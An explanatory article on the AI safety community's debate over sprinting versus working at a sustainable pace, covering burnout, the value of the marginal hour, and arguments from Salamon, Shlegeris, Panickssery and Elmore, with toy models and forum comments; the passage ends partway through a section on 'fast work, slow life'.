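# Urgency and overwork in AI safety: the sprint versus marathon debate

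## What the debate is about

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters, disagree about how hard they should work. Many expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, within years. Some conclude they should treat the time left as a sprint. Others answer that the work is a marathon, and that people who sprint will drop out or lose their judgment.

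Individual researchers face this choice every week. If AGI may arrive in three years, a timeline that heads of leading AI companies have given publicly, should a researcher work 40 hours this week or 70?

A 70-hour week means working ten hours a day with no day off. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week. A 40-hour job leaves 72 of those hours for meals, travel, chores, exercise, children and friends, while a 70-hour job leaves 42. But 30 extra hours a week for 48 weeks a year add up to 4,320 hours over three years, which is more than two years of work at 40 hours a week. Much of the debate is about whether those extra hours are nearly as valuable as the ordinary ones.

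People also give up more than time. Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon (2022) reported that various people had told her they had put parts of normal life on hold because AI was an emergency. She was especially unhappy about people who set aside their hopes for a partner or children for this reason.

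### The work and the people

AI safety covers jobs that have little in common. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and how to detect when they don't. Policy staff draft rules and brief governments. Others run organizations, raise money, train newcomers or organize protests. Twelve hours of mathematics is very different from twelve hours of event logistics, so a claim about long hours that holds for one job may not hold for another.

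A person's timelines are their estimate of how long it will be until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most people's estimates span a range. Salamon wrote in 2022 that she would not be too surprised if the period of highest risk were only a couple of years away, or more than thirty.

Most people in this debate belong to one of two overlapping communities. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Rationalists, whose community centers on the website LessWrong, try to think more clearly, and they worried about AI long before it was a popular concern. Members of both communities work at safety nonprofits and on the safety teams of AI companies, and they carry on much of the debate in forum posts and long comment threads. Their work and private lives mix. *What happens after we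 bring people into AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people in the San Francisco Bay Area talking about AI safety at lunch, with their housemates, and at parties.

### Sprint, steady pace, crunch and burnout

A sprint is a period of working well above a sustainable pace, at the expense of rest, health or other goals. Salamon calls this "borrowing from the future", and her examples include skipping sleep, meals and exercise, running up credit card debt and calling in favors from friends. A steady pace is a workload a person could keep up for many years.

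"Sprint" and "marathon" describe a pace relative to what a person can sustain, so a 60-hour week can be a sprint for one person and a steady pace for another. In *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, a manager in the effective altruism movement wants teammates who do their best work on a sustainable 60 hours a week to work 60, and those who do their best on 40 to work 40.

Crunch is prolonged overtime before a deadline. The word comes from video game development, where the overtime is typically compulsory. In AI safety, the related term "final crunch time" means the last months or years before transformative AI, when some people expect most of the useful safety work to happen. The word "final" matters because people in the same circles have also used "crunch time", in an older sense, to mean the whole present century.

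Burnout ordinarily means lasting exhaustion and detachment from work that reduce a person's capacity to do it. The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, similarly defines it as a syndrome of exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness, resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. WHO classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Salamon uses the word more loosely, for working hard at the expense of one's long-term resources and capacities. Her usage does not require the reduced effectiveness in WHO's definition, so someone can be burning out while still producing a great deal.

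Burnout is also distinct from long hours. A senior program manager suggested in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* that burnout in the field can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. If so, a 40-hour limit may not protect people who spend the rest of the week worrying.

### The marginal hour

The marginal hour is the last hour added to a working week. Its value can differ greatly from that of the average hour, and much confusion about overwork comes from mixing up the two.

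Suppose a researcher produces 40 units of useful work in a 40-hour week. It doesn't matter what the units are. Here are two things that could happen if the week grows to 70 hours:

| Week | Hours | Total output | Average output per hour | Change in output per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 40 | 1.0 | |
| Long, total output rises | 70 | 49 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Long, total output falls | 70 | 35 | 0.5 | about −0.17 |

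In the 70-hour week, the researcher averages 0.7 units an hour instead of 1.0, but still produces 49 units, nine more than in a 40-hour week. Someone who cared only about this week's output would therefore work the 70 hours. But the 30 extra hours add only 0.3 units each on average, so a researcher deciding whether to go home for dinner should weigh dinner against 0.3 units an hour, not the 1.0 that an ordinary hour yields.

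In the week with 35 units, the extra hours did more harm than good. A tired person usually gets something done, but can also launch the wrong experiment on Saturday night and then spend Monday and Tuesday finding out why the results make no sense. Each added hour may have felt productive at the time, but the lost time comes out of the first 40 hours of the following week.

Average output per hour falls once an additional hour produces less than the average, but total output falls only if the additional hour does more harm than good. So if people get less done per hour after 50 hours a week, that alone is not a reason to stop at 50 for someone who wants to maximize total output.

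*Thinking at the margin*, an entry in a glossary of effective altruist concepts, says that marginal value normally declines, but it can also rise. In a job with 20 hours a week of unavoidable meetings and email, a 40-hour week leaves 20 hours for research and a 70-hour week leaves 50. The longer week increases working hours by 75% and research time by 150%, which could make up for a good deal of fatigue. *Increasing returns to effort are common*, a LessWrong post, includes the startup version of the idea, which is to work as hard as possible for four years instead of at low intensity for forty.

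The answer also depends on the time period considered. A 70-hour schedule might raise total output for a month but lower it by the end of the year. How much that matters depends on a person's discount rate on labor, meaning how much less an hour of work is worth if it comes later. Someone who expects many new researchers to join the field soon may think an hour today is worth two hours in a couple of years. For that person, extra output now can justify a larger loss of output later.

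### Output, personal cost and what employers may expect

People who argue about hours are often arguing about three separate questions.

Whether more hours yield more output is a factual question, and the answer probably varies with the job. *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, urges people who work 30 to 40 hours a week to think about trying 60, but its author grants that the experiment may be less worthwhile for intellectual research than for operations, entrepreneurship or community-building.

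Whether more output is worth the personal sacrifice depends on what else a person wants from life, so measuring output can't settle it. Someone can believe that a 70-hour week would produce more and still turn it down. A commenter on the same post thought the advice suited only people who care overwhelmingly more about their impact on the world than about things like time with family and friends, have already found a workload of about 38 hours comfortable for a couple of years, and are emotionally stable.

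Salamon worries that people who set aside their deepest goals damage their ability to care about anything, though she considers this the hardest of her opinions to justify. If she is right, some personal sacrifices also make people's work worse.

Part of the debate is whether an organization may expect long hours from its staff. Someone can think that working 70 hours a week is right for them and still think a workplace would suffer if it demanded this. Employees differ in stamina and in how easily they can refuse. An employer can also create the expectation without stating it. *Hiking an analogy for sustainable work*, written by a manager, points out that "take the time off you need" is hard to take to heart when it comes from a boss who seems to work all the time.

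People often use an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. From a founder who thrives on 80-hour weeks, we learn something about that founder's output but very little about what to require of a new hire. Likewise, evidence that long hours make people miserable doesn't settle whether they get more done.

### Three positions and the disagreements between them

The main positions, in a sentence each:

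1. Sprint now: little time may remain and the stakes are enormous, so people who are able to work far beyond an ordinary week should do it and accept some cost to themselves.

2. Keep a steady pace: nobody knows when AGI will arrive or which safety work will help, so people will contribute more by protecting their health, judgment and curiosity over many years.

3. Save the sprint for later: the most valuable work will come in final crunch time, so people should build up skills, savings and good habits now and spend their reserves then.

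These positions overlap. Salamon, who favors a steady pace, is glad to see people push their limits on work that excites them. Saving the sprint for later still leaves work to do now. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra recommended using the time before crunch time for things that inherently take a long time to prepare. Some people in the field don't identify with any of these positions. They set their hours by what a project demands and say they would work about as hard if AGI were thirty years away.

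Those who do take sides part on these points:

- How near the deadline is, how sure anyone can be of it, and how near it would have to be to justify giving up health, relationships or savings.

- When the valuable work happens. If most of it has to wait for more advanced AI systems, exhaustion today is a poor trade. If early work shapes everything after it, waiting is the mistake.

- What the marginal hour yields in research, management and other kinds of safety work.

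- Whether tiredness and lost sleep damage judgment as well as speed. A slow researcher loses some output, while one with bad judgment may spend a year on the wrong project.

- Whether anyone knows what to do. Salamon says her view hinges more on this than on timelines. Working brutal hours to pay the mortgage can make sense, because the homeowner knows exactly what will save the house, and she doubts that AI safety has any such map. *A simple argument for trying less hard*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, adds that some safety work may do net harm, and that people who push themselves very hard are worse at noticing. They have less slack, the unused time and attention that lets a person see problems and change course.

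- Whether emergency framing helps, that is, treating AI risk as an emergency that suspends ordinary rules and commitments. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a campaigner with PauseAI US, a group that wants to pause AI development, complains that would-be volunteers take her three-to-six-year strategy as a sign that she isn't serious. Her own reading is that they want her to panic.

- Whether each person is answerable for the outcome itself, whatever their assigned role. Rationalists call this heroic responsibility. It makes it hard to say when anyone has done enough.

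- Who decides, and who pays. A researcher who chooses a sprint bears most of the cost, but a director who chooses one for the staff does not. Competition sharpens the problem, since some AI startups now work something close to 996, which The Pragmatic Engineer explains as 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, and a safety team on 40 hours may wonder whether it can keep up.

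## The case for working extreme hours now

People rarely make this case in public. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, suggested that a high level of burnout in the field might be optimal. Anna Salamon disagreed at length, but first thanked him for saying something that might get social pushback. Another effective altruist suspects that forum discussions of the question stay shallow because arguing for harder work looks bad. Readers have to piece the case together from a few essays and many comments, in which the writers often say they are unsure.

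### Clearing the hiring bar

Shlegeris was responding to Salamon's claim that people working on AI risk burn out more often than is optimal. He thought, "unconfidently", that a reasonable number of people are good enough to hire if they can consistently work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work only 35. Such a person might do the most good in expectation by trying to work 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out and permanently leaving alignment work (making AI systems do what people intend).

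Working longer hours matters more when it determines whether someone gets hired. Ordinarily, going from 35 hours a week to 60 adds at most 71% to someone's output, and probably less because of fatigue. But if nobody will hire the person at 35 hours, turning down the extra 25 means losing the output of the first 35 as well.

Shlegeris added that the gamble looks especially good to anyone who discounts future labor steeply, such as someone who expects many newcomers. A hypothetical example shows how much the discount rate matters. Suppose one person works 60 hours a week for two years, burns out and never returns, while another works 35 hours a week for thirty years. Suppose also that the steady worker's first year counts as one unit, and that every hour is equally productive at the time it is worked.

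| How fast work loses value | Two years at 60 hours, then nothing | Thirty years at 35 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.4 | 30 |
| Halves every two years | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Halves every year | 2.6 | 2.0 |

If the value of work halves every year, burning out after two years achieves more than working thirty years at a comfortable pace, though if work keeps its value, burning out loses most of a career. The hiring bar strengthens the case for risking burnout, because a steady worker who doesn't get the job contributes only what they can do elsewhere. Burnout is also only a risk, and people who turn out to tolerate 60 hours do much better than the middle column shows.

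But two years is a generous guess for someone who can't sustain the pace. The table also leaves out experience, which could make the steady worker's tenth year far better than the first. Salamon rejected the steep discount partly because of this effect of experience.

Another commenter thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether you burn out. They suggested trying many jobs on many teams to find one you can do for 60 hours a week, noticing which parts of the work energize or drain you, and getting more done per hour. That would test much of what Shlegeris wants to test, with less risk of burnout. This approach helps less if the only job that matters requires 60 hours a week.

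### Learning faster and becoming exceptional

In *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants*, Arjun Panickssery compares working hours to donations. Effective altruists often discuss an obligation to give money away, but a person's impact also depends on their productivity. Hard work could also replace frugality as a costly signal of commitment. He suggests that the movement could have a softer norm for work, just as it asks most people to give 10% of their income rather than everything above a modest salary.

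He relies on anecdotes about top performers, which he thinks are a better guide than research on working hours. He agrees with Lynette Bye, a productivity coach, that most of that research is poor. Chief executives often work more than 50 hours a week, and Silicon Valley is both very productive and famous for long hours.

The people he quotes are less encouraging about intellectual work. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, could manage about five hours a day of the harder kinds of writing or programming, but could work "all the time" when running a startup. The philosopher Will MacAskill guessed that the first three hours give about two-thirds of the value of an eight-hour day, and wasn't convinced that going from eight hours to ten adds anything in the long term. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said working harder can often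 raise output by 25% at most.

Panickssery's argument from learning is stronger. Someone who works more hours finishes more projects and tries more ways of working, so they improve faster, especially early in their career. Suppose a person's output per hour grows by 20% a year if they work 40 hours a week and by 30% a year if they work 60. After five years, the person working 60 hours produces about 1.5 times as much per hour and works 1.5 times as many hours, so their weekly output is about 2.2 times as high. The extra hours can then be worthwhile even if they added little in the first year.

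This argument assumes that people learn as much per hour when tired as when rested. One reader replied that long hours may help people collect data faster, but that they should work less or take a vacation to learn from the data they already have. For example, a programmer who ships twice as many features gets twice as much feedback, but still needs time to work out why users ignored half of those features.

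Panickssery also argues that people overrate the risk of burnout if most of their impact comes from a small chance of becoming a very high performer. He suggests that someone at the 99th percentile may be 100 or more times better than someone at the 90th. Suppose an ordinary career is worth 1, an exceptional one is worth 100, and long hours raise the chance of an exceptional career from 1% to 2%. Long hours are then slightly better on average, even if everyone who fails to become exceptional burns out and achieves nothing. If an exceptional career is worth only 10, long hours are worse on average once more than about 9% of those who fail to become exceptional burn out.

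The argument therefore depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody has measured. A critic found the factor of 100 implausible for operations, entrepreneurship and community-building, the jobs for which Panickssery most recommends the experiment. The critic had done some community-building and doubted that 20 extra hours would be nearly as valuable as the first 40. They also thought it entirely plausible that stimulants and long hours were thousands of times more likely to burn them out than to turn them into another Paul Erdős, the prolific mathematician who took amphetamines almost daily.

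Several readers objected that the evidence suffers from survivorship bias, because people who worked the same hours and burned out don't appear in books about great achievers. Panickssery anticipated this and answered that the bias matters less if top performers are the people you hope to imitate. That only partly answers the objection. Even if every great founder worked 80 hours a week, a would-be founder also needs to know how many people worked 80 hours and failed, and whether the great founders would have succeeded on 50. The anecdotes also conflict, since another forum member guessed that the hyperproductive people they knew worked 30 to 50 hours a week.

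### The best ideas

David Althaus, a researcher, suspected in his twenties that people, perhaps especially lazy or selfish ones who wanted to work less, exaggerated burnout. Then he pushed himself to work more and burned out. In a comment on Panickssery's post, he wrote that a researcher's best ideas are probably about 100 times as important as their average one. People who care mainly about how many hours they work may pick ideas that are easy to write up. Finding a good idea can look like reading for pleasure. He came up with most of the core ideas for one of his articles after substantially cutting his hours.

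Althaus and Panickssery both think a few exceptional results matter far more than all the ordinary ones. Panickssery concludes that people should take risks to become exceptional, while Althaus concludes that researchers should protect whatever conditions produce their rare good ideas. A commenter on Shlegeris's argument agreed with Althaus and saw no meaningful correlation between hours and insight. The commenter cited the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example of someone who succeeds without working long hours.

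Ben Eisenpress argued in another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that working more hours can at most double or triple what a person gets done, while aiming higher can easily multiply it by ten. His example was Jensen Huang, who works long hours but also pushed Nvidia to expand beyond graphics cards.

Someone who favors long hours can accept all of this, because the two gains multiply. A researcher who picks a problem ten times as important and also doubles their output does twenty times as much good. The objection holds only if long hours make people choose worse problems, which is what Althaus says happened to him. He also said he would be much more optimistic about people pushing hard if they have very short timelines and are young, healthy and robust, which describes many people in AI safety.

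### Stimulants and tunnel vision

Panickssery's advice on stimulants drew stronger objections than his advice on hours. He cited a survey of people who take nootropics (drugs and supplements meant to improve thinking), in which the chance of a "life-changing" effect was 12.5% for Adderall, a prescription amphetamine, and 12% for weightlifting. A reader pointed out that the figures were self-reported, with no control group or blinding, and that Panickssery had left out the survey's figures on side effects.

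Althaus took amphetamines in moderate doses, no more than twice a week, and for a few months they helped. He then developed low mood, fatigue and insomnia, so gradually that he needed another few months to work out the cause. Several of his friends tried the same thing, and it didn't turn out well for any of them. Another commenter found that stimulants increased their feeling of productivity much more than their output. While taking them, the commenter regularly lost three to six hours at a time to side questions they would otherwise have avoided.

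Long hours can have a similar effect without drugs. A commenter whose "sweet spot" was 50 to 68 hours a week reported that above 60, they thought only about work for weeks and felt they were solving problems even while doing something else. They liked this, but thought that "the wheels come off" at 70 hours or more, and that any job a person can do for that long probably isn't cognitively demanding. Another reader described a friend at a startup who took a stimulant every day and realized only many months later that the company was going nowhere.

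Narrow focus is especially dangerous in a field where people disagree about which projects help. One suggestion in the same discussion was to set aside some working time to check one's thinking, which is a sensible remedy if people do it even when they are busy.

### Why now, and how fast to live

One argument for hurrying applies especially to AI safety. It comes from a comment on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post proposing that the community rethink its focus on doom if little seems to have changed by then. The commenter thought hard work now is "more leveraged" than hard work later because people are only now starting to take notice of AI. On this view, established powers will increasingly dominate the field and control the narrative as time passes. For example, a policy researcher who helps draft a government's first AI law may achieve more than one who spends years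 trying to amend it.

The commenter would have worked harder that year in exchange for more burnout later, if that had been a realistic option. They sort of tried it, but burned out immediately, and too much for it to seem useful even in the short term.

Rafael Ruiz, a philosopher and PhD student, takes urgency much further in an essay that defends living in the "Fast World", where everyone expects AI to transform everything within years. He was replying to his friend Sarah, who thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in the Fast World but live a slow life outside it. She finds the Fast World bearable for minutes or hours at a time. She admits that returning to ordinary life is a form of denial, but recommends it anyway.

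Ruiz thinks the denial is the problem. If AI may soon bring abundance or extinction, the people who understand this have little time to influence the outcome. Because there are so few of them, each should try to multiply their impact. Ruiz also sees less to lose than Sarah does. Evenings at the pub with friends and other people's weddings are fine in moderation, but they aren't what makes Ruiz's life worth living.

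Ruiz admits to being unusual, and anyone weighing this advice should take that seriously. The Fast World requires little sacrifice from someone who would rather read about physics than go to a wedding. One reader with the opposite preference concluded from the same timelines that good experiences matter even more if there is not much life left. Ruiz also treats an hour of leisure and an hour of work as interchangeable "setting burnout aside", but burnout is most of what people disagree about. Ruiz doesn't work directly on AI safety and would give very different advice to someone who did, perhaps to dig deep into a single topic.

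A commenter who had experienced mania (the abnormally high energy and mood seen in bipolar disorder) and hypomania (its milder form) found the essay uncomfortably familiar. They listed an overriding sense of urgency, fast talking and thinking, unusually long and productive hours, a feeling of having special power over humanity's future, and decisions that others consider reckless. They weren't diagnosing Ruiz, and they allowed that some people may live this way in perfect mental health.

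They also pointed out that when the work really does seem critical to humanity's future, it is hard to tell a grandiose delusion from a rational conclusion. Ordinarily, a friend who hears "I have to finish this or everyone may die" knows that something is wrong, but in AI safety the friend may agree. The urgency may still be real, but the person loses a warning that protects people in most other jobs.

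Another reader objected that speed isn't the same as impact, and that taking in more information faster doesn't show which task deserves the time. Hard problems need feedback and correction, and someone who rushes through them makes mistakes that they have to fix later.

### Hard work as a duty

An April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues from duty and doesn't estimate how much anyone would get done. Its author is uncertain how dangerous AI development is, but assumes for the sake of argument that safety advocates are in a conflict with AI developers and need many people to work on slowing AI down. Some people won't join because they fear disrupting technological progress, which relieves so much suffering. The author compares them to conscientious objectors.

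According to the author, conscientious objectors kept their reputation by doing work at least as miserable and critical as a soldier's. Some volunteered for a wartime starvation study at the University of Minnesota. On this view, people who choose more comfortable safety work, such as developing alignment technology, also have a duty to those in less comfortable roles. The objectors often met that duty by working so hard that nobody could call their jobs comfortable.

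The post doesn't say how many hours people should work, and it deliberately leaves burnout aside. Its weakness is that it measures work partly by how unpleasant it is. The Minnesota volunteers suffered because the researchers could not study starvation without hungry people. An alignment researcher who stays until midnight to match a campaigner's discomfort may get tired without contributing anything more. The argument explains why some people would feel ashamed to go home at five better than it shows that they should stay.

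### Is 70 hours a reasonable default?

Some people in the field report that very long hours are effective. In response to an article recommending a sustainable work culture, Dan H wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that many researchers find "great returns" working 80 or more hours a week, and that many successful labs have their members work a lot. Rockwell asked forum members about their schedules in *How many hours is your standard workweek?* (December 2022). One person reported working 60 to 80 hours, reaching 80 only when a project needed it, and enjoying the job so much that it didn't feel like work.

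Someone who recommends working 60 hours a week and someone who recommends 40 may have nearly the same amount of work in mind, because reported hours can include time not spent working. Niel Bowerman of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, whom Panickssery quotes as an example of a hardworking manager, spent 45 to 60 hours a week in the office. His time tracker showed about 35 to 40 hours after he excluded meals, chatting and breaks, and some of those went on meetings and email. Another forum member, who had managed 10 to 15 people and tracked their own time in detail, said that almost no one works the very long hours people claim, especially for many months.

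The most detailed argument about a specific number of hours took place in 2025, in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*. A commenter named Ben wrote that he worked 70 hours some weeks and 50 hours others, depending on the work, and took as little vacation as he could psychologically manage, about two to four weeks a year. As far as he could recall, simply deciding to work harder had always failed.

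After someone urged him to take all his vacation, another commenter defended 70 hours a week, with two to four weeks off, as a "non-crazy default if it feels good". If sleep and getting ready for bed take nine hours a day, 70 hours is about two-thirds of the time left in the week. The commenter started by assuming that more work produces more output, and that someone who feels good while working a lot is probably getting more done. Even if people perform better when rested, more rest is worthwhile only if its benefit is larger than the value of the work they give up, including any advantage from finishing sooner.

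An opponent answered that 70 hours a week is definitely too many to maximize output, because people "get dumb fast after hour 40". Working longer hours, the opponent said, gets more done for about the first 12 weeks and then backfires. The opponent, who had said the same things as Ben and the defender before burning out, thought the field needed to keep them both. The opponent cited a "robust" literature in organizational psychology for these limits, but knew of it only secondhand and named no study.

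The opponent's argument about vacation depends on much weaker assumptions. Someone who works 50 weeks a year and takes two more weeks off loses 4% of their working time. They break even if the time off makes them just over 4% more productive in the remaining 48 weeks. A person could easily believe vacation has this effect and still work 70 hours in each of those weeks.

The defender remained quite skeptical, having kept up similar schedules for far longer than 12 weeks, but was interested in seeing a detailed literature review. They were working closer to 60 hours a week at the time and thought it made sense to work up to 70. Their experience is good evidence that some people can sustain long hours, but it doesn't show how much the same person would have produced in 50 hours a week.

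A third participant doubted that long hours cause burnout at all. In their experience, burnout comes when effort stops leading to results, or results stop leading to anything enjoyable. If they are right, a researcher making steady progress might do well on 70 hours a week, while one who is stuck could burn out on 40.

The case for 70 hours came with a concession about organizations. A comment in the thread called the existing evidence a weak prior that personal experience can easily overturn, but bet, though not at extreme odds, that organizational cultures emphasizing more than about 60 hours a week hurt productivity unless the organization takes special care to hire people who suit such a culture. One reason was that organizations often stick to a weak assumption despite blatant evidence against it. An employee whose director believes in a six-day week has to come in on Saturday even if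 the sixth day produces nothing, while a researcher who sets their own hours can stay home. A lab whose standards people can meet only by working 60 hours would also have to distinguish those who thrive on that schedule from those who are merely willing to try it, and Shlegeris's argument encourages both to apply.

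## The case for a steady pace

In her reply to Shlegeris, Anna Salamon didn't claim that long hours never pay. She described a world in which she would agree with him, then explained why she thought the AI safety field wasn't in it. Her answer rests on two principles from *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*

### How long the emergency lasts, and whether anyone knows how to end it

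Salamon's first principle is that the longer an emergency will last, the more normal life should look during it. Someone with five hours to deal with a crisis may do well to skip sleep, while someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping as usual tonight. A person might neglect other needs for longer before their work suffers, such as exercise for weeks or friends for months.

Salamon's second principle is that how much of ordinary life to give up depends on how well people know what would fix the problem, as well as on timelines. Expecting AGI next spring is therefore not enough reason to drop most of it. Reading widely, learning crafts and making friends build general abilities that also help with problems nobody has foreseen. It makes sense to give them up for something known to work. When people don't know what would work, Salamon thinks the general abilities are more likely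 to help than whatever a person would get in exchange, even if time is short. For all she knows, most people burning themselves out on a particular path could contribute at least as much over five years by building those abilities instead.

In a toy model of how the two principles interact, two researchers start on the same project. One sprints, gets 50% more done every year, and never notices if the project is useless. The other works at an ordinary rate and, if the project is useless, recognizes this after one year and switches once to another project. The table shows how likely the original project must be to succeed for sprinting to be the better choice.

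| Years until AGI | If the second project is sure to be useful | If the second project is as doubtful as the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any chance | Any chance |
| 2 | Above 50% | Any chance |
| 5 | Above 62% | Above 38% |
| 10 | Above 64% | Above 44% |

Someone who gives their project a one-in-three chance should keep a steady pace whether AGI is ten years away or five, so short timelines alone don't overturn Salamon's conclusion. Better evidence about the project could change that person's decision.

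The model also shows two limits to her argument. With a year left, the steady researcher discovers the mistake too late to act on it. And when researchers can't tell good projects from bad ones, the case for switching weakens along with the case for sprinting. They gain less by changing course, so slowing down helps only if they learn something by doing so.

Salamon relies here on an argument about slack. In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, Raemon distinguishes purposeful work, rest, and mulling over things that have no immediate bearing on either. People with too much to do give up the mulling first. If they skip too much rest, they eventually spend a week exhausted and have to recover, but nothing similar forces them to mull. They miss thoughts they might have had and never find out. Raemon, whose team had recently taken on many difficult projects at once, thinks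 this matters most for problems nobody knows how to solve, such as AI alignment.

### Is leisure really an investment?

Some of Salamon's readers thought she was too generous about what people do with free time. Ben Pace pointed out that much of daily life, such as texting friends and watching YouTube, makes people happy or raises their status without making them more capable. If so, people lose less by giving up an evening than Salamon assumes.

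Another commenter, steven0461, asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could be more useful than another hour thinking about AI risk. Salamon never worked out that comparison. She told a different reader that weighing trade-offs makes sense in short crises that people understand well, but that elsewhere she prefers to act from something deeper than calculation. That won't persuade anyone who wanted the comparison. A better answer is that the hour of Egyptology replaces the last working hour of the week. It may well be less useful than a rested hour of thinking about AI and still be more useful than the 65th hour.

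Rob Bensinger liked the post but thought many people need something closer to the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and aren't fragile. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do and too rarely attempt difficult or frightening things. She added that these are often the same people who burn themselves out.

She also suggested looking at how people live to tell whether worry about AI is helping them. The worry can be a wake-up call that leads them to exercise, keep their home in good order and stop believing comfortable excuses. If it isn't helping, they may rely on stimulants, live in an unpleasant home and have no time for textbooks. Anyone can apply this test without first deciding when AGI will arrive.

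She has little evidence that the second pattern is common. She could name five people who had told her, unprompted, that AI safety or effective altruism had cost them their serious hobbies or interests, and she guessed there were about 20 more. One reader wondered whether people in a group prone to depression would neglect themselves whatever they worked on.

Around 2016, Salamon wanted a child, but decided that short timelines and her ability to contribute meant she probably shouldn't have one. She consulted people she trusted, and the decision seemed to work. Later she found it hard to care about anything, and easier to look as if she was trying. She thinks the decision contributed to this, though she found the connection hard to see.

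### When Salamon would agree with Shlegeris

Salamon would agree with Shlegeris if a single engineering project, such as Redwood's experiments, were the only thing that could affect AI safety, and if each person's work on it mattered for only a year or two before AGI or many newcomers arrived. In that case, she thought people working obsessively for 60 hours a week would probably produce more than the same people working 35. They might even feel saner, since people who kept to 35 hours might do so by shutting out how much the work mattered. She would still keep vacations and days of rest, because without them she expected "a lot of people working hard at dumb subtasks".

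She didn't think the real world met either condition. In 2022 she thought AGI was probably more than five years away. The field was growing, but not extremely fast, and a new researcher could hope to improve enough in two years to roughly offset the larger number of colleagues. An organization would also want veterans who knew its methods.

She had made the opposite bet. In 2009 she told herself that she needed to work hard for only about five years, maybe ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, and that this made it okay to cut corners. Thirteen years later, she thought her part was still not negligible.

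There was also no single project that mattered more than everything else. After a gathering of prominent effective altruists, a friend of hers joked that everyone asked which of 30 organizations you worked for, though all agreed that none had more than a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Those chances add up to at most 3%, and her friend complained that almost nobody was discussing the other 97%.

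This also weakens Shlegeris's argument about the hiring bar, since someone who narrowly misses it can do useful work elsewhere. A hire who narrowly clears it adds only the difference between themselves and the next candidate, or else takes up the time of already scarce managers. If the runner-up would have done 90% as well, the extra hours give the project only a tenth of one person's work.

Her last reason was that the work is subtle. The field needs people who notice when a project has stopped making sense, and who will backtrack even if they lose face. In most cases she expected more of this from people averaging 35 hours a week than from people averaging 60. Her dispute with Shlegeris depends on this claim, which she supported with reasons but no measurements.

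Salamon didn't object to people trying a 60-hour week to see what happens, especially if the idea appealed to them. But that appeal offers little protection against burnout. Critch warns in *Fun does not preclude burnout* that several of his friends, especially ones interested in effective altruism, burned out while having fun.

### Do those conditions hold in late 2026?

The time condition is closer to being met now. In 2025, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. Someone who still believes that in late 2026 would put about even odds on being within Salamon's window of a year or two. Others in the field expected AGI in the 2030s, so by their forecasts the condition isn't met yet.

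The newcomers could also be AI agents. If agents take over most safety engineering by 2028, an hour of an engineer's work will be worth much less by then, whether or not anyone calls the agents AGI. People who are good at choosing research questions or catching agents' mistakes might instead become more valuable. The same forecast can therefore justify patience for them, even if it gives engineers a reason to hurry.

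The field still has no single project that everyone knows will work, but some people have such a project for a few weeks. A tester with a list of dangerous abilities to check before a model's release knows what to do and by when, as does a policy analyst with an amendment to finish before a vote. Both of Salamon's principles allow these people to sprint. A researcher who doubts that their method will work on future models is in a different position because they still don't know what to do, even if they expect AGI in two years and so have a deadline.

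### Elmore's long war

Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US and has a three-to-six-year strategy, thinks panic makes people abandon the plans most likely to work. Protests need a lot of cooperation and start small, so volunteers who feel they have no time get frustrated and hope instead for a viral video, which one person can make in a few days. She thinks such a video does very little good in expectation.

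A slow plan can be the better bet even if it may not finish in time. Suppose a four-year campaign has a 10% chance of succeeding if AGI doesn't arrive first, and there is a 50% chance that AGI does arrive first. The campaign then has a 5% chance of succeeding overall, which is five times the chance of a quick video that has a 1% chance.

Elmore suspects that many people repeat "three years" like a mantra, telling themselves they only have to keep going that long before they either succeed or die. Some are so burnt out that they can see an upside to dying. She wants activists to settle in for a "long war" and live good lives while they contribute to it.

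A commenter objected that this seems to give up on the worlds with the shortest timelines. The reply was that people in a hurry might not be working on those worlds at all, and might just be panicking and talking themselves out of real work because it would take too long. The reply was also that if nothing could help within three years, people should stop wasting time on trying to help that soon and do things that take longer.

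That is a good answer to someone who spends all day posting, but a weak one to someone with a useful project that takes six months. Elmore's work also suits her argument unusually well, because building a protest movement takes years, while a programmer can fix a security flaw within a week.

A week later, Elmore (2024) gave a more useful rule in *Cutting AI Safety down to size*. AI could cause many harms, which will arrive at different speeds, and people can undo some of them, so she wants people to time their work by when they can intervene rather than when they expect disaster. Under this rule, a campaigner should hurry if a legislature votes next month, even if AGI is twenty years away, and someone who expects AGI in three years doesn't have to hurry everything. She grants that people may be able to scare themselves into working a little harder in the short term, but thinks inflated urgency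 leads to burnout.

### Fast work, slow life

Ruiz was answering Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's essay *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* (January 2025). He calls her position "fast work, slow life." Most of her reasons for living slowly outside work concern other people.

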